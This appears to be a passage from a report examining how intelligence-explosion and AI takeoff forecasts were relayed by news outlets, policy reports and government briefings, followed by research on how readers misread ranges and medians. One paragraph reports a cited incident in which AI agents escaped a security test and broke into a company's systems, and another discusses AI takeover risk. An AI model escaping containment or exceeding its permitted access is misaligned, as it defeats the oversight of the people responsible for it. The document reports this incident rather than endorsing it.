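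The authors are more open about the other obstacles. Nobody knows whether experiments need more computing power as the biggest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress, so progress may depend on data that AI generates and checks itself. That works well in mathematics and coding, but perhaps less well in biology. The authors also write that AI's boost to research productivity has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

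### Months-long projects by mid-2028

The authors write that some "tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest" that AI will have automated months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. According to an endnote, the estimate extrapolates METR's time horizon, which at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

The authors put AI's current range at tasks that take experts hours to days. A rough calculation can start from a two-day task and cover the 21 months from the paper's release to mid-2028. If task length doubled every three months, AI would reach tasks of about 250 working days, or a year of work. Doubling every four months, the rate Kokotajlo now uses, would give about three and a half months of work, and doubling every seven months would give about three weeks. The mid-2028 date is still plausible if the trend is somewhat slower,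 but not if it returns to the original one.

METR's best-known time horizon is the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, but "automated" suggests something more reliable. The endnote says only that tasks of this length are within the range of "many" research projects, but the main text omits "many".

Stan kept "some tentative extrapolations suggest" but changed the paper's "will be automated" to "could be". In South Korea, 정 (2026) reported in the iNews24 article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that such projects could be mostly automated within two years. The two-year figure is about right, but the article omits "tentative". It includes the condition "if this trend continues", but the trend it has just described is the rising share of Anthropic's work that AI does. A reader would think the researchers had projected that share forward, when they had used METR's task lengths.

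*„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, from Romania's HotNews, and *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), from Russia's MK.ru, both relay *The Guardian*'s report. Both say AI could "fully" automate such projects by 2028, so the wording probably came from *The Guardian*. "By 2028" can mean before that year begins, six months earlier than the date given in the paper. The paper discusses full automation in a separate, vaguer claim that the possibility of automating all AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

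### Seven articles in one week

Two Chinese articles gave the five-week figure in detail. On 5 October the technology outlet QbitAI published 梦瑶 (2026), *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*, which gave the figure with all three conditions. Later that day the financial news site Wallstreetcn ran 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, with the five weeks in the headline. The two articles are very similar, and both say that a million AI researchers couldn't squeeze a three-month training run into five minutes, a comparison that isn't in the paper. One probably drew on the other, or both on a third source. The Wallstreetcn article's calculation omits the condition that no other bottleneck emerges. A later section mentions some bottlenecks but doesn't connect them to the five weeks.

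Both writers also say near the top that a year's progress might take five weeks "in extreme cases". This hedge misdescribes the calculation, which uses average central estimates of *r*. Readers would assume that the figure came from an unusually fast run in a range of results, but it is unlikely to come true because its conditions are hard to meet.

Both articles have a subheading that links the five weeks to the millions of AI researchers, as if the size of the workforce produced the speed. The paper's calculation does not use the number of researchers.

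In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, an article for the American news site Axios, Olson (2026) writes that "in one scenario" a year's worth of advances could occur in a matter of weeks. The article doesn't explain the scenario, but later calls an explosion "far from certain" and lists four things that could prevent it. Olson's worst slip is to write that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion, where the paper says "could". Readers who stop before the doubts will think the article predicts an explosion.

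The Greek site Infocom left out the five weeks and called the explosion an uncertain possibility. The table compares the seven articles, with translated headlines and, for Infocom, the opening claim.

| Article | Conditions on the faster pace | Hedges | Obstacles to an explosion | Headline or opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, Axios | None named; "in one scenario" | "Far from certain", but also "will create" | Computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns, training time | AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion" |
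| Infocom | No five-week figure | "Could"; calls it uncertain | Computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns | Automation "could trigger" an "intelligence explosion" |
| 정, iNews24 | No five-week figure | "Could"; "if this trend continues" | None | The age of AI developing AI… scholars: "Intelligence explosion, threat to humanity" |
| HotNews | No five-week figure | "Preliminary evidence"; threshold not yet reached | None, only delays in using new inventions | "AI godfathers" worry that the technology will undergo a dangerous "explosion" |
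| MK.ru | No five-week figure | "Preliminary" evidence; threshold not yet reached | None, only delays in using new inventions | AI godfathers warn of a rapid "intelligence explosion" |
| 梦瑶, QbitAI | All three | "In extreme cases"; threshold not yet clearly crossed | Computing power, data, experiment time, diminishing returns | Hinton publishes his first RSI paper |
| 董, Wallstreetcn | Full automation and steady returns | "In extreme cases"; threshold not yet clearly crossed | Computing power, data, experiment time, diminishing returns | A year of today's AI progress may in future take only 5 weeks |

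"RSI" in the QbitAI headline stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. Both Chinese headlines credit the paper to Hinton, its fifth listed author.

Nobody reported the credible intervals for *r*. The two Chinese articles gave the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which a reader could easily mistake for the full range of uncertainty. An explosion would then seem certain once AI does all the research, since every value in that range is above 1.

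The obstacles that HotNews and MK.ru mention, supply chains and regulation, could slow the use of new inventions after an intelligence explosion. The authors raise these when discussing its effects on society. Neither article mentions the obstacles that could stop AI from accelerating at all, such as a shortage of computing power.

Two more sites relayed the same *Guardian* report, so the four headlines show how different editors handled one source. Romania's Digi24 used a quotation containing "could" in its headline, *„Nașii” AI avertizează asupra unei „explozii a inteligenței*. Greece's enikos.gr called the explosion "uncontrolled" in *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, while HotNews chose "dangerous" and MK.ru chose "rapid". Translation may explain some of the difference. In the sentence urging politicians to act in time, Digi24 described progress as "uncontrolled",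 HotNews as becoming "impossible to control" and MK.ru as "rapid". The English word was probably "runaway", which can mean either fast or out of control.

### How "leads" became "autonomously completed"

The paper's best evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from an index Anthropic published on 17 September, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

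The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

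Early coverage mostly kept these distinctions. Campbell (2026) put Anthropic's verb in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any measured area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* added that the company wasn't claiming Claude could build its successor independently. Raj's headline, "AI is now building AI", was the boldest, but the article itself was careful.

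Eleven days after Anthropic's announcement, Chan, Hinton and their co-authors described the same number as the share of R&D work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". The supervision matches Anthropic's description, but "completed" and "autonomously" do not. Claude does only most of a task at AL4, and full autonomy on Anthropic's scale is AL5, where Claude's share is zero. They also put the starting point at 1% in March, while Anthropic's announcement put it at under 1% in February, and both could be right.

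The web summary of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on the site of GovAI, the first author's research group, omits "autonomously" but still describes AI systems as "completing" the 26%. The press mostly followed either this version or the one with "autonomously". Infocom used the web summary's version, Stan wrote that AI did the work with "only light human supervision", and 정 wrote that AI had finished it by itself while people only supervised.

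Wallstreetcn shows the effect most clearly, because it covered the figure twice. In September, 杨 headlined an article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, putting "leads" in quotation marks and noting that recursive self-improvement had not been achieved. 杨 concluded that AI was quickly taking a larger part in AI research but could not yet do it alone. In October, 董 wrote in the summary at the top of an article on the same site that the share of R&D work AI completes autonomously had soared from 1% to 26%, and mentioned the supervision only further down. Since the site had described the figure correctly in September, the change probably came from the paper.

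The QbitAI article, by contrast, restored the caveats that the paper had dropped. 梦瑶 used the paper's wording, then warned in two sentences that the number doesn't mean Claude has automated a quarter of all Anthropic's research, and that Claude doesn't yet work fully unsupervised on any kind of task that Anthropic measured.

Counting Davidson's five-year median for AI research from Anthropic's 26% probably starts it too early, even though that figure is above his 20% milestone. Davidson counts tasks that AI could do in place of people, while at AL4 a person still sets the task and supervises it. Readers have a chance to notice this difference when the 26% is described as work that AI "leads", but not when it is described as work that AI "autonomously completed".

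### What the authors' own summaries left out

The paper is not to blame for how its five-week figure was reported. It states the full automation condition just before the figure and the last two conditions in the same sentence as the figure. Whoever put the figure in a headline had to take it out of that sentence, since it appears in neither the abstract nor the web summary. The paper also has the word "tentative" next to the 2028 date.

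Some qualifications were already missing from the paper's own abstract and web summary. The abstract says AI is "on track" to take over most, and perhaps all, AI research within a few years. The body predicts only "much more substantial automation" over the next few years and says full automation should be taken seriously. The web summary says "some experts" think full automation "could" happen, but it doesn't mention that the evidence includes a tentative extrapolation. Neither the abstract nor the web summary mentions that AI's productivity gains are still below the threshold for an intelligence explosion. HotNews and MK.ru, working from *The Guardian*, did report this.

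The most serious omission is in the web summary's treatment of obstacles. According to the summary, the feedback loop could accelerate progress, "overcoming frictions such as diminishing returns to research labor and hard-to-automate tasks". The authors think the evidence on those two frictions is fairly favourable, but limited or indirect. The summary doesn't mention computing power, data or long training runs, on which they call the evidence mixed or say they have no direct evidence. The same phrase introduces the relevant section of the paper, but the full list of obstacles follows within a few paragraphs.

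Infocom's article shows how this affects a writer working from the summary. Most of the article follows GovAI's text closely, including the mention of experts who think full automation could come within a few years. When it turns to the obstacles, it lists limited computing power first and attributes the list to the authors "according to Axios". The paper discusses computing power at length, but Infocom's Greek readers learned of this obstacle only because Axios had reported it.

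## Takeoff figures in policy documents, hearings and briefings

Officials and legislators heard many warnings about AI in 2026, but the reports and briefings described here gave them hardly any takeoff durations. The written reports set out what AI might be able to do by 2030. The scientists and executives who addressed governments in person gave a deadline, a date by which disaster was a serious risk, or no number. RAND's report is a partial exception because it describes Davidson's model, though without the model's numbers.

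### Four scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Yoshua Bengio and others, February 2026) brings together scientific evidence for policymakers. Its chapter on the years to 2030 gives a range of outcomes, from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and reports "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The range comes from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy.

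| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | Moore's law for computer chips |
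| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Each scenario describes a single year, so the table doesn't give a takeoff duration or show officials how much warning to expect. In the fastest scenario, AI could have gone from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them in four months or in four years. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, and that some experts expect the fastest scenario's abilities to arrive decades later.

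The OECD paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios and describes them as "not predictions". However, the experts consulted for it expected 2030 to look something like the two middle scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. This detail appears in the paper's last chapter, but not in its executive summary or in the Safety Report's account of the scenarios. Readers who see the four scenarios listed without it may give each a one-in-four chance.

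The fastest scenario also shares an assumption with AI 2027. To estimate how long a task AI could complete by mid-2030, Hobbs and colleagues suppose that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. This is essentially the curve that titotal criticised because it reaches infinity in a finite time. That problem matters less here because, if the first doubling takes seven months, the curve doesn't become infinite until about 70 months after late 2025, well after the scenario ends. Hobbs and colleagues also report the result only as "more than a month" and present it as one of four possibilities.

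This format is easy to summarize accurately because it has no median to quote, so even a short summary has to give a range. The Australian Department of Industry's summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, keeps the range of outcomes, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins lists the four scenarios for its clients.

### A speed-up with a probability

The Safety Report does contain one compression figure, from a pilot study in which researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, would soon fit into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events, gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. The report doesn't specify whose estimate that was, but it must be mainly the superforecasters', since the specialists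 had started at 20%.

Six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up, the same as the "three years in one" to which Davidson and Houlden gave about 60%. The 18% and 60% estimates rest on different conditions, so a legislator who saw them in separate briefings might overestimate how much the experts disagree, though some disagreement is likely. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI already does all of a company's research, which is a much stronger condition than beating people at month-long projects.

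The Safety Report presents this figure carefully, giving its source, both groups of forecasters and the condition. In the next paragraph, it says that if each advance in AI research makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". That sentence is much easier to quote, but it has a condition without a probability or source, and it describes a more extreme outcome than the one the forecasters were asked about.

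Ranges go out of date as well. The report projected, from a doubling time of seven months, that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate. In September, Bengio and his co-authors tentatively projected in their intelligence explosion paper that AI would handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. That roughly matches the OECD's "progress continues" scenario, but two years earlier. The measures aren't identical, but February's middle case looked slow by autumn. The report's leaders knew about this problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had issued an early update to the previous edition because policymakers needed evidence more often than once a year.

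### "Maybe a year"

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

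Geoffrey Hinton's one-year figure is a deadline for legislation. He gave a separate figure for the arrival of superintelligence, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said predictions had once been 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and that many researchers were now saying "only a few years". In the published remarks he didn't explain how a one-year deadline follows from an arrival in a few years. He may have been allowing time for laws to take effect, or he may have thought that people could lose control before superintelligence arrives. Neither number is a takeoff duration, and he named no study for either.

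Legislators may not have heard the one-year figure. NDTV Profit reports that Hinton gave the warning during the briefing, but HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) reports that he gave it on his way out.

News reports soon confused the two numbers. Turkey's Cumhuriyet article *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* first reports the deadline correctly, but two sentences later it adds "maybe a year" to the end of the quotation about superintelligence, so that researchers seem to expect superintelligence within a year. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* keeps the deadline but changes superintelligence to "general intelligence (AGI)", an easier milestone.

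Hinton was also blunter in person than on paper. He told reporters that AI "is going to get out of control unless we do something". The intelligence explosion paper, which came out twelve days later with him as an author, is far more tentative. The remark and the paper are compatible, but someone who heard only the remark would not know how much doubt the paper contains.

The bills before Congress don't appear to depend on the one-year figure. Sanders had already announced his proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The Senate's bipartisan draft concerned catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", in the words of Senator Ted Cruz quoted by Semafor. Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed requiring developers to be able to slow or shut down dangerous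 systems. Lieu cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said it showed how quickly an imagined risk can become real.

### The Security Council, without numbers

A week after the Capitol briefing, on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. In the main news reports, neither gives a takeoff duration or a date. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), which quotes them at the greatest length, reports Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that AI could move faster than institutions can respond. Amodei spoke of capabilities "accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

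The words about timing came from other sources. Bengio, who also spoke, called the dangers "real and imminent", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The article's opening sentence refers to AI systems that "could soon improve themselves", where "soon" is the reporter's summary. An ambassador could reasonably take "imminent" or "soon" to mean months or a decade.

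Six days earlier, Anthropic had published its estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research, so Amodei had a relevant number available, but the measures he asked for didn't depend on one. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways of verifying compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents. The United States opposed a global regulator, while France and China called for stronger international frameworks or rules. Nobody in these accounts based an argument on how long a takeoff would last, although that affects whether countries have time to negotiate a treaty.

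### Three years, from Toronto to Dublin

Hinton had another chance to brief politicians on 13 November, when the EU's heads of government met in Dublin for their first summit discussion devoted to AI. But the figure in the headlines came from Paul Christiano, the researcher whose definition of slow takeoff Davidson cites. He had told an audience in Toronto that Monday that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. A takeover, in which AI seizes control from people, can follow a takeoff of any length, so the three-year figure measures neither the duration of takeoff nor the time to a capability milestone.

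On the Wednesday, Hinton said that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than us within ten years, but that Christiano "sort of says, this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". He called that terrifying and said he would tell government leaders on Friday. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”: Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders* (2026) quotes both men in English. The quotations in the coverage date from before the session, so they show only what Hinton planned to tell the leaders.

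Other outlets preferred the three years and gave them to Hinton:

- Világgazdaság's *A mesterséges intelligencia „keresztapja” szerint az emberiség elpusztulhat* (2026), a Hungarian report based on *The Telegraph*, credits Hinton with the warning that people could lose control within three years. It doesn't mention Christiano.
- Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, from Romania and also based on *The Telegraph*, credits the figure to Hinton at the top, then quotes Christiano saying it.
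- NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026), from Turkey, has the same mistake in its headline, but a subheading explains that the estimate came from Toronto.
- The Danish tabloid B.T. went furthest. The headline on the article by Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, translates as "Nobel-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years".

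B.T. changed the speaker, turned a risk into a certainty and replaced losing control with dying. Christiano had distinguished losing control from dying. Știrile ProTV quotes him saying that even if people survived, a takeover would end human self-determination. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which may be the source of "kill" in the headline, but he gave no date for that.

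The summit's results don't seem to depend on any of these figures. European Council President António Costa had invited Hinton before the Toronto lectures, and many leaders came mainly to discuss catching up with the United States and China. They also discussed cooperation on safety, and Costa announced that they would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later.

### A range or a warning

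| Text or briefing | Figure given | Its source | Range and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8–20% chance of six years' progress in two | Survey of forecasters | Two groups, one condition; four scenarios |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Abilities in 2030 | Expert interviews and trends | Four scenarios, no probabilities |
| Hinton, Washington | "Maybe a year" to act | None named | "Maybe"; "unless we do something" |
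| Altman and Amodei, New York | None | None | "If managed poorly" |
| Christiano, Toronto | High risk of takeover within three years | His own judgement | Shorter period with a lower risk |

The Safety Report argues that policymakers need the range. It describes two pitfalls, underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to advances that may never have much practical effect, and recommends planning for several scenarios. Officials sometimes ask for the range too. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, objected to the title "AI 2027" because it hid the range of dates. A bare number is also easy to dismiss. Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, called Hinton's 10% estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity "not grounded on science". And if September 2027 passes without disaster, Hinton's "maybe a year" will look wrong to many people, even if he was right that the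 time to legislate was short.

But a range can also make it easy to do nothing, because a minister given four equally weighted scenarios can plan for the most comfortable one. Someone drafting a law needs to be warned that there may be no time to draft it later, and "a takeoff of a few months can't be excluded" conveys this in one sentence. Hinton wants developers to prove to an independent body that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, and officials can judge whether that is sensible without a median takeoff duration.

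Which view is right depends on the decision. Incident reporting, model testing and the ability to shut a system down are worth having whether takeoff lasts one year or ten, so a plain warning is enough to justify starting them. Pausing development has much greater downsides, as does relying on a treaty that may take years to negotiate. For those decisions it matters whether the chance of a very short takeoff is 1% or 30%, and none of the warnings to governments gave a probability. Davidson's 2023 forecast did, putting a one-in-ten chance on a takeoff under four months and the same chance on one over twenty years. Although those numbers are old, a legislator would have learned from them that the danger might come very quickly but also might not.

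## Experiments on how readers understand medians, ranges and conditional results

A legislator who had Davidson's full table of percentiles could still have misread it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people read forecasts of temperatures, elections and climate, and participants made several mistakes that would matter for takeoff figures, sometimes with an explanation in front of them. None of the experiments described here used takeoff durations, so they indicate which mistakes to expect but not how many readers of a takeoff forecast would make them.

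### The edges of a range

Weather forecasters sometimes give a predictive interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments comparing such intervals with one-number forecasts. Participants estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Those given the interval were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, were more decisive and expected a narrower spread of temperatures than those given one number.

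In these experiments, people given a single temperature assumed a range around it, and that range was wider than people given an interval expected. They could draw on their experience of the weather to do this, but nobody has experienced an AI takeoff, so a reader who hears "three years" has little to base a range on.

The interval also led to a new mistake. Among participants who saw it as a bar on a chart, with a key explaining it, roughly a third took the top and bottom of the bar for the day's high and the night's low, as if the forecasters were sure of both. People who read the same range in words made this mistake far less often. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call it the deterministic construal error, which means taking a picture of uncertainty for a picture of something definite. They suspect that laboratory studies understate the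 problem, because most experimenters tell participants at the start that the picture shows uncertainty, and newspaper readers aren't told this.

A reader could treat a takeoff range the same way, taking "0.8 to 12.5 years" as two forecasts, one fast and one slow, or as the shortest and longest takeoffs possible. In Davidson's model, one in five of the runs that finish by 2100 falls outside that range.

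A range alone doesn't show which values inside it are most likely, so readers have to guess. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave participants prediction intervals for the yearly rainfall of invented towns and asked how likely the rainfall was to land within various distances of the middle. The correct distribution was roughly a bell curve. Participants who saw very wide intervals, built to contain the rainfall 95% of the time, more often imagined a curve that was too flat or thought every value in the range about equally likely. They did better with intervals built for around 75%. Participants who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall, but they were also more prone to treat all values in the range as equally likely.

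That habit would badly distort a takeoff forecast, because takeoff durations cluster toward the short end of the range. If every duration between 0.8 and 12.5 years were equally likely, the median would be more than six and a half years, but the median in Davidson's model is 2.9 years. A reader who sees only the range could therefore expect a takeoff more than twice as long as the model's median.

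Probabilities still help most people make better decisions. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, examined whether they benefit everyone or only some users. In the version that Grounds later published with Joslyn, participants chose between paying to keep roads free of ice and risking a larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They made better decisions when they also had the probability of freezing, except for those with extremely low numeracy, whose decisions did not get worse.

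### The line and the cone

The "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps is a well-known example of a forecast that people misread. It shows where the centre of the storm may go, and in 2004 the usual version also had a thin black line down the middle for the most likely track. After that year's hurricane season, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, interviewed officials and journalists, searched Florida newspapers and analysed 962 public comments on the graphic.

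Broad and colleagues concluded that the line and the outline of the cone led many people to think the track was more certain than it was. Some people who lived away from the line, or just outside the cone, decided that they were safe. The study can't show how common the mistake was, because it was exploratory and not an experiment, and because public comments come from people who cared enough to write. Broad and colleagues don't claim that the graphic caused anyone to stay at home.

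On a hurricane forecast map, the line resembles a median and the cone resembles a percentile range. According to *Cone of Uncertainty*, a review by the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, the National Hurricane Center began offering a version without the line in 2007 and made it the default on its website in 2009. People still misunderstood the cone after that, judging by a later study covered in the Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane 'cone of uncertainty,' study shows*.

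Dangerous conditions can also occur outside a hurricane forecast cone, because the cone covers only the probable path of the storm's centre. A model's percentile range likewise leaves out the chance that its equations are wrong. A reader who treats the 90th percentile as the edge of danger, as some people in Florida treated the edge of the cone, overlooks both that chance and the 10% of the model's own results that lie above the 90th percentile.

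### One percentage taken for another

Election forecasters can describe the same race by vote share or by the chance of winning. For example, a candidate polling at 52% with a four-point margin of error has about an 84% chance of winning, if the polls are as accurate as that margin implies. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share would expect a landslide.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) tested how probability forecasts affect voters. They showed a national sample of Americans a hypothetical race, either as a probability of winning or as the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. People who saw the probability were substantially more certain who would win. The Pew Research Center, where Messing worked at the time, adds that such forecasts can give people the impression that one candidate will win more decisively. The forecasts also decreased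 turnout in the experiments.

Some of this extra certainty is reasonable, since an 84% chance is a strong lead and most people don't know how much a two-point advantage is worth. Confusing the two percentages is an error, and readers of takeoff reports have many chances to make it. Davidson's summary uses percentages for both the share of tasks that AI can do and the chance that takeoff lasts a given time. Forethought's paper has two estimates of 60% for different events. A hurried reader could think there is a 20% chance of takeoff.

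### Words for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines its probability terms numerically. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. David Budescu and colleagues found that Americans didn't read the terms that way, then repeated the test in a 2014 study with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People interpreted the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term, people's interpretations moved towards the official meaning and they distinguished the terms better. The pattern was much the same in every sample.

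The words used to describe a probability affect readers apart from the size of the probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich et al., 2025) reports a series of experiments, largely with native English speakers in Britain. People thought a prediction had less scientific agreement behind it when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

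This evidence suggests that Davidson and Houlden were right to add a number when they wrote "probably (~60%)". RAND's "a few years rather than decades" uses only words. Readers of a phrase such as "a very fast takeoff is unlikely" may put the chance near 50% and also think that experts disagree about it.

### Ranges and trust

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, testing whether admitting uncertainty reduces credibility, as many science communicators assume. They presented facts and figures on subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of the uncertainty. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, and another was a replication with a national sample. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty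 in words. Giving a numerical range barely reduced trust.

This should reassure anyone deciding whether to print "0.8 to 12.5 years", but only moderately, because these were facts about the present, and a range around a migration figure is usually narrow. Davidson's range is far wider, and some readers may conclude that he knows nothing.

In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015) presented people with experts who revised a climate forecast given as a range, such as 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming by 2100. People trusted an expert who narrowed the range more than one who widened it. But widening is often the honest revision. Davidson agreed with a forum reader that Forethought's range for the limits of software should probably be wider, and these experiments suggest that publishing a wider range would lose him some trust.

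### "Half of AI researchers"

The most repeated statistic about AI risk comes from a survey, and its history shows how a median can be quoted without the question it answered. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and got 738 responses, some of them partial. It gave each person a random selection of questions so that the survey could include more. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) includes three questions that touched on human extinction.

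| Question | Who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outdo people at every task? | Most respondents | 5% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | A random subset of 149 | 5% |
| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | A random subset of 162 | 10% |

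*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (March 2023), opens with a plane that half its engineers give a 10% chance of crashing. It reports that over 700 researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" took part in a survey, and that half of them gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". This combines the number of people in the whole survey, the wording of the general extinction question and the answer to a separate question about control. The median answer to the general question was 5%. The respondents were conference authors, and many had no connection with the leading companies.

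The essay's "half" is close to the result for a different question, in which 48% of the larger group gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. But that category is broader than extinction, and a quarter of the respondents gave it 0%.

The critique *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes two later, shorter versions of the claim. Tristan Harris's website kept the point about control but reduced the outcome to extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark dropped control as well, writing in *Time* that half of the researchers put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more.

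The critique counts 81 people who gave 10% or more, out of 162 who answered, and misleadingly calls this a response rate of 4%. Most respondents never saw the question, because AI Impacts hadn't assigned it to them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that a randomly chosen subset is an unbiased sample of the rest, and that in the 2023 edition 96% of the people who saw an average question answered it. The small subset does make the result less precise. With 162 answers, the share giving 10% or more could easily be between 42% and 58% among all the people who replied to the survey, and 83% of the people invited didn't reply at all.

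The 10% is also the odd result of the three. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so nobody can consistently think extinction from loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI in general. But different people answered the two questions. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace calls the result weird and suggests that the different samples may explain it. The survey page also mentions the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 people, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, which puts the famous "half" at the top of the range.

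Retellings also misstate medians. Semafor reported the 2023 result as a majority thinking there was "a 5% chance", but a median of 5% means that at least half gave 5% *or more*. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that about 5% of researchers expect disaster, which would imply a small group of pessimists and an unworried majority.

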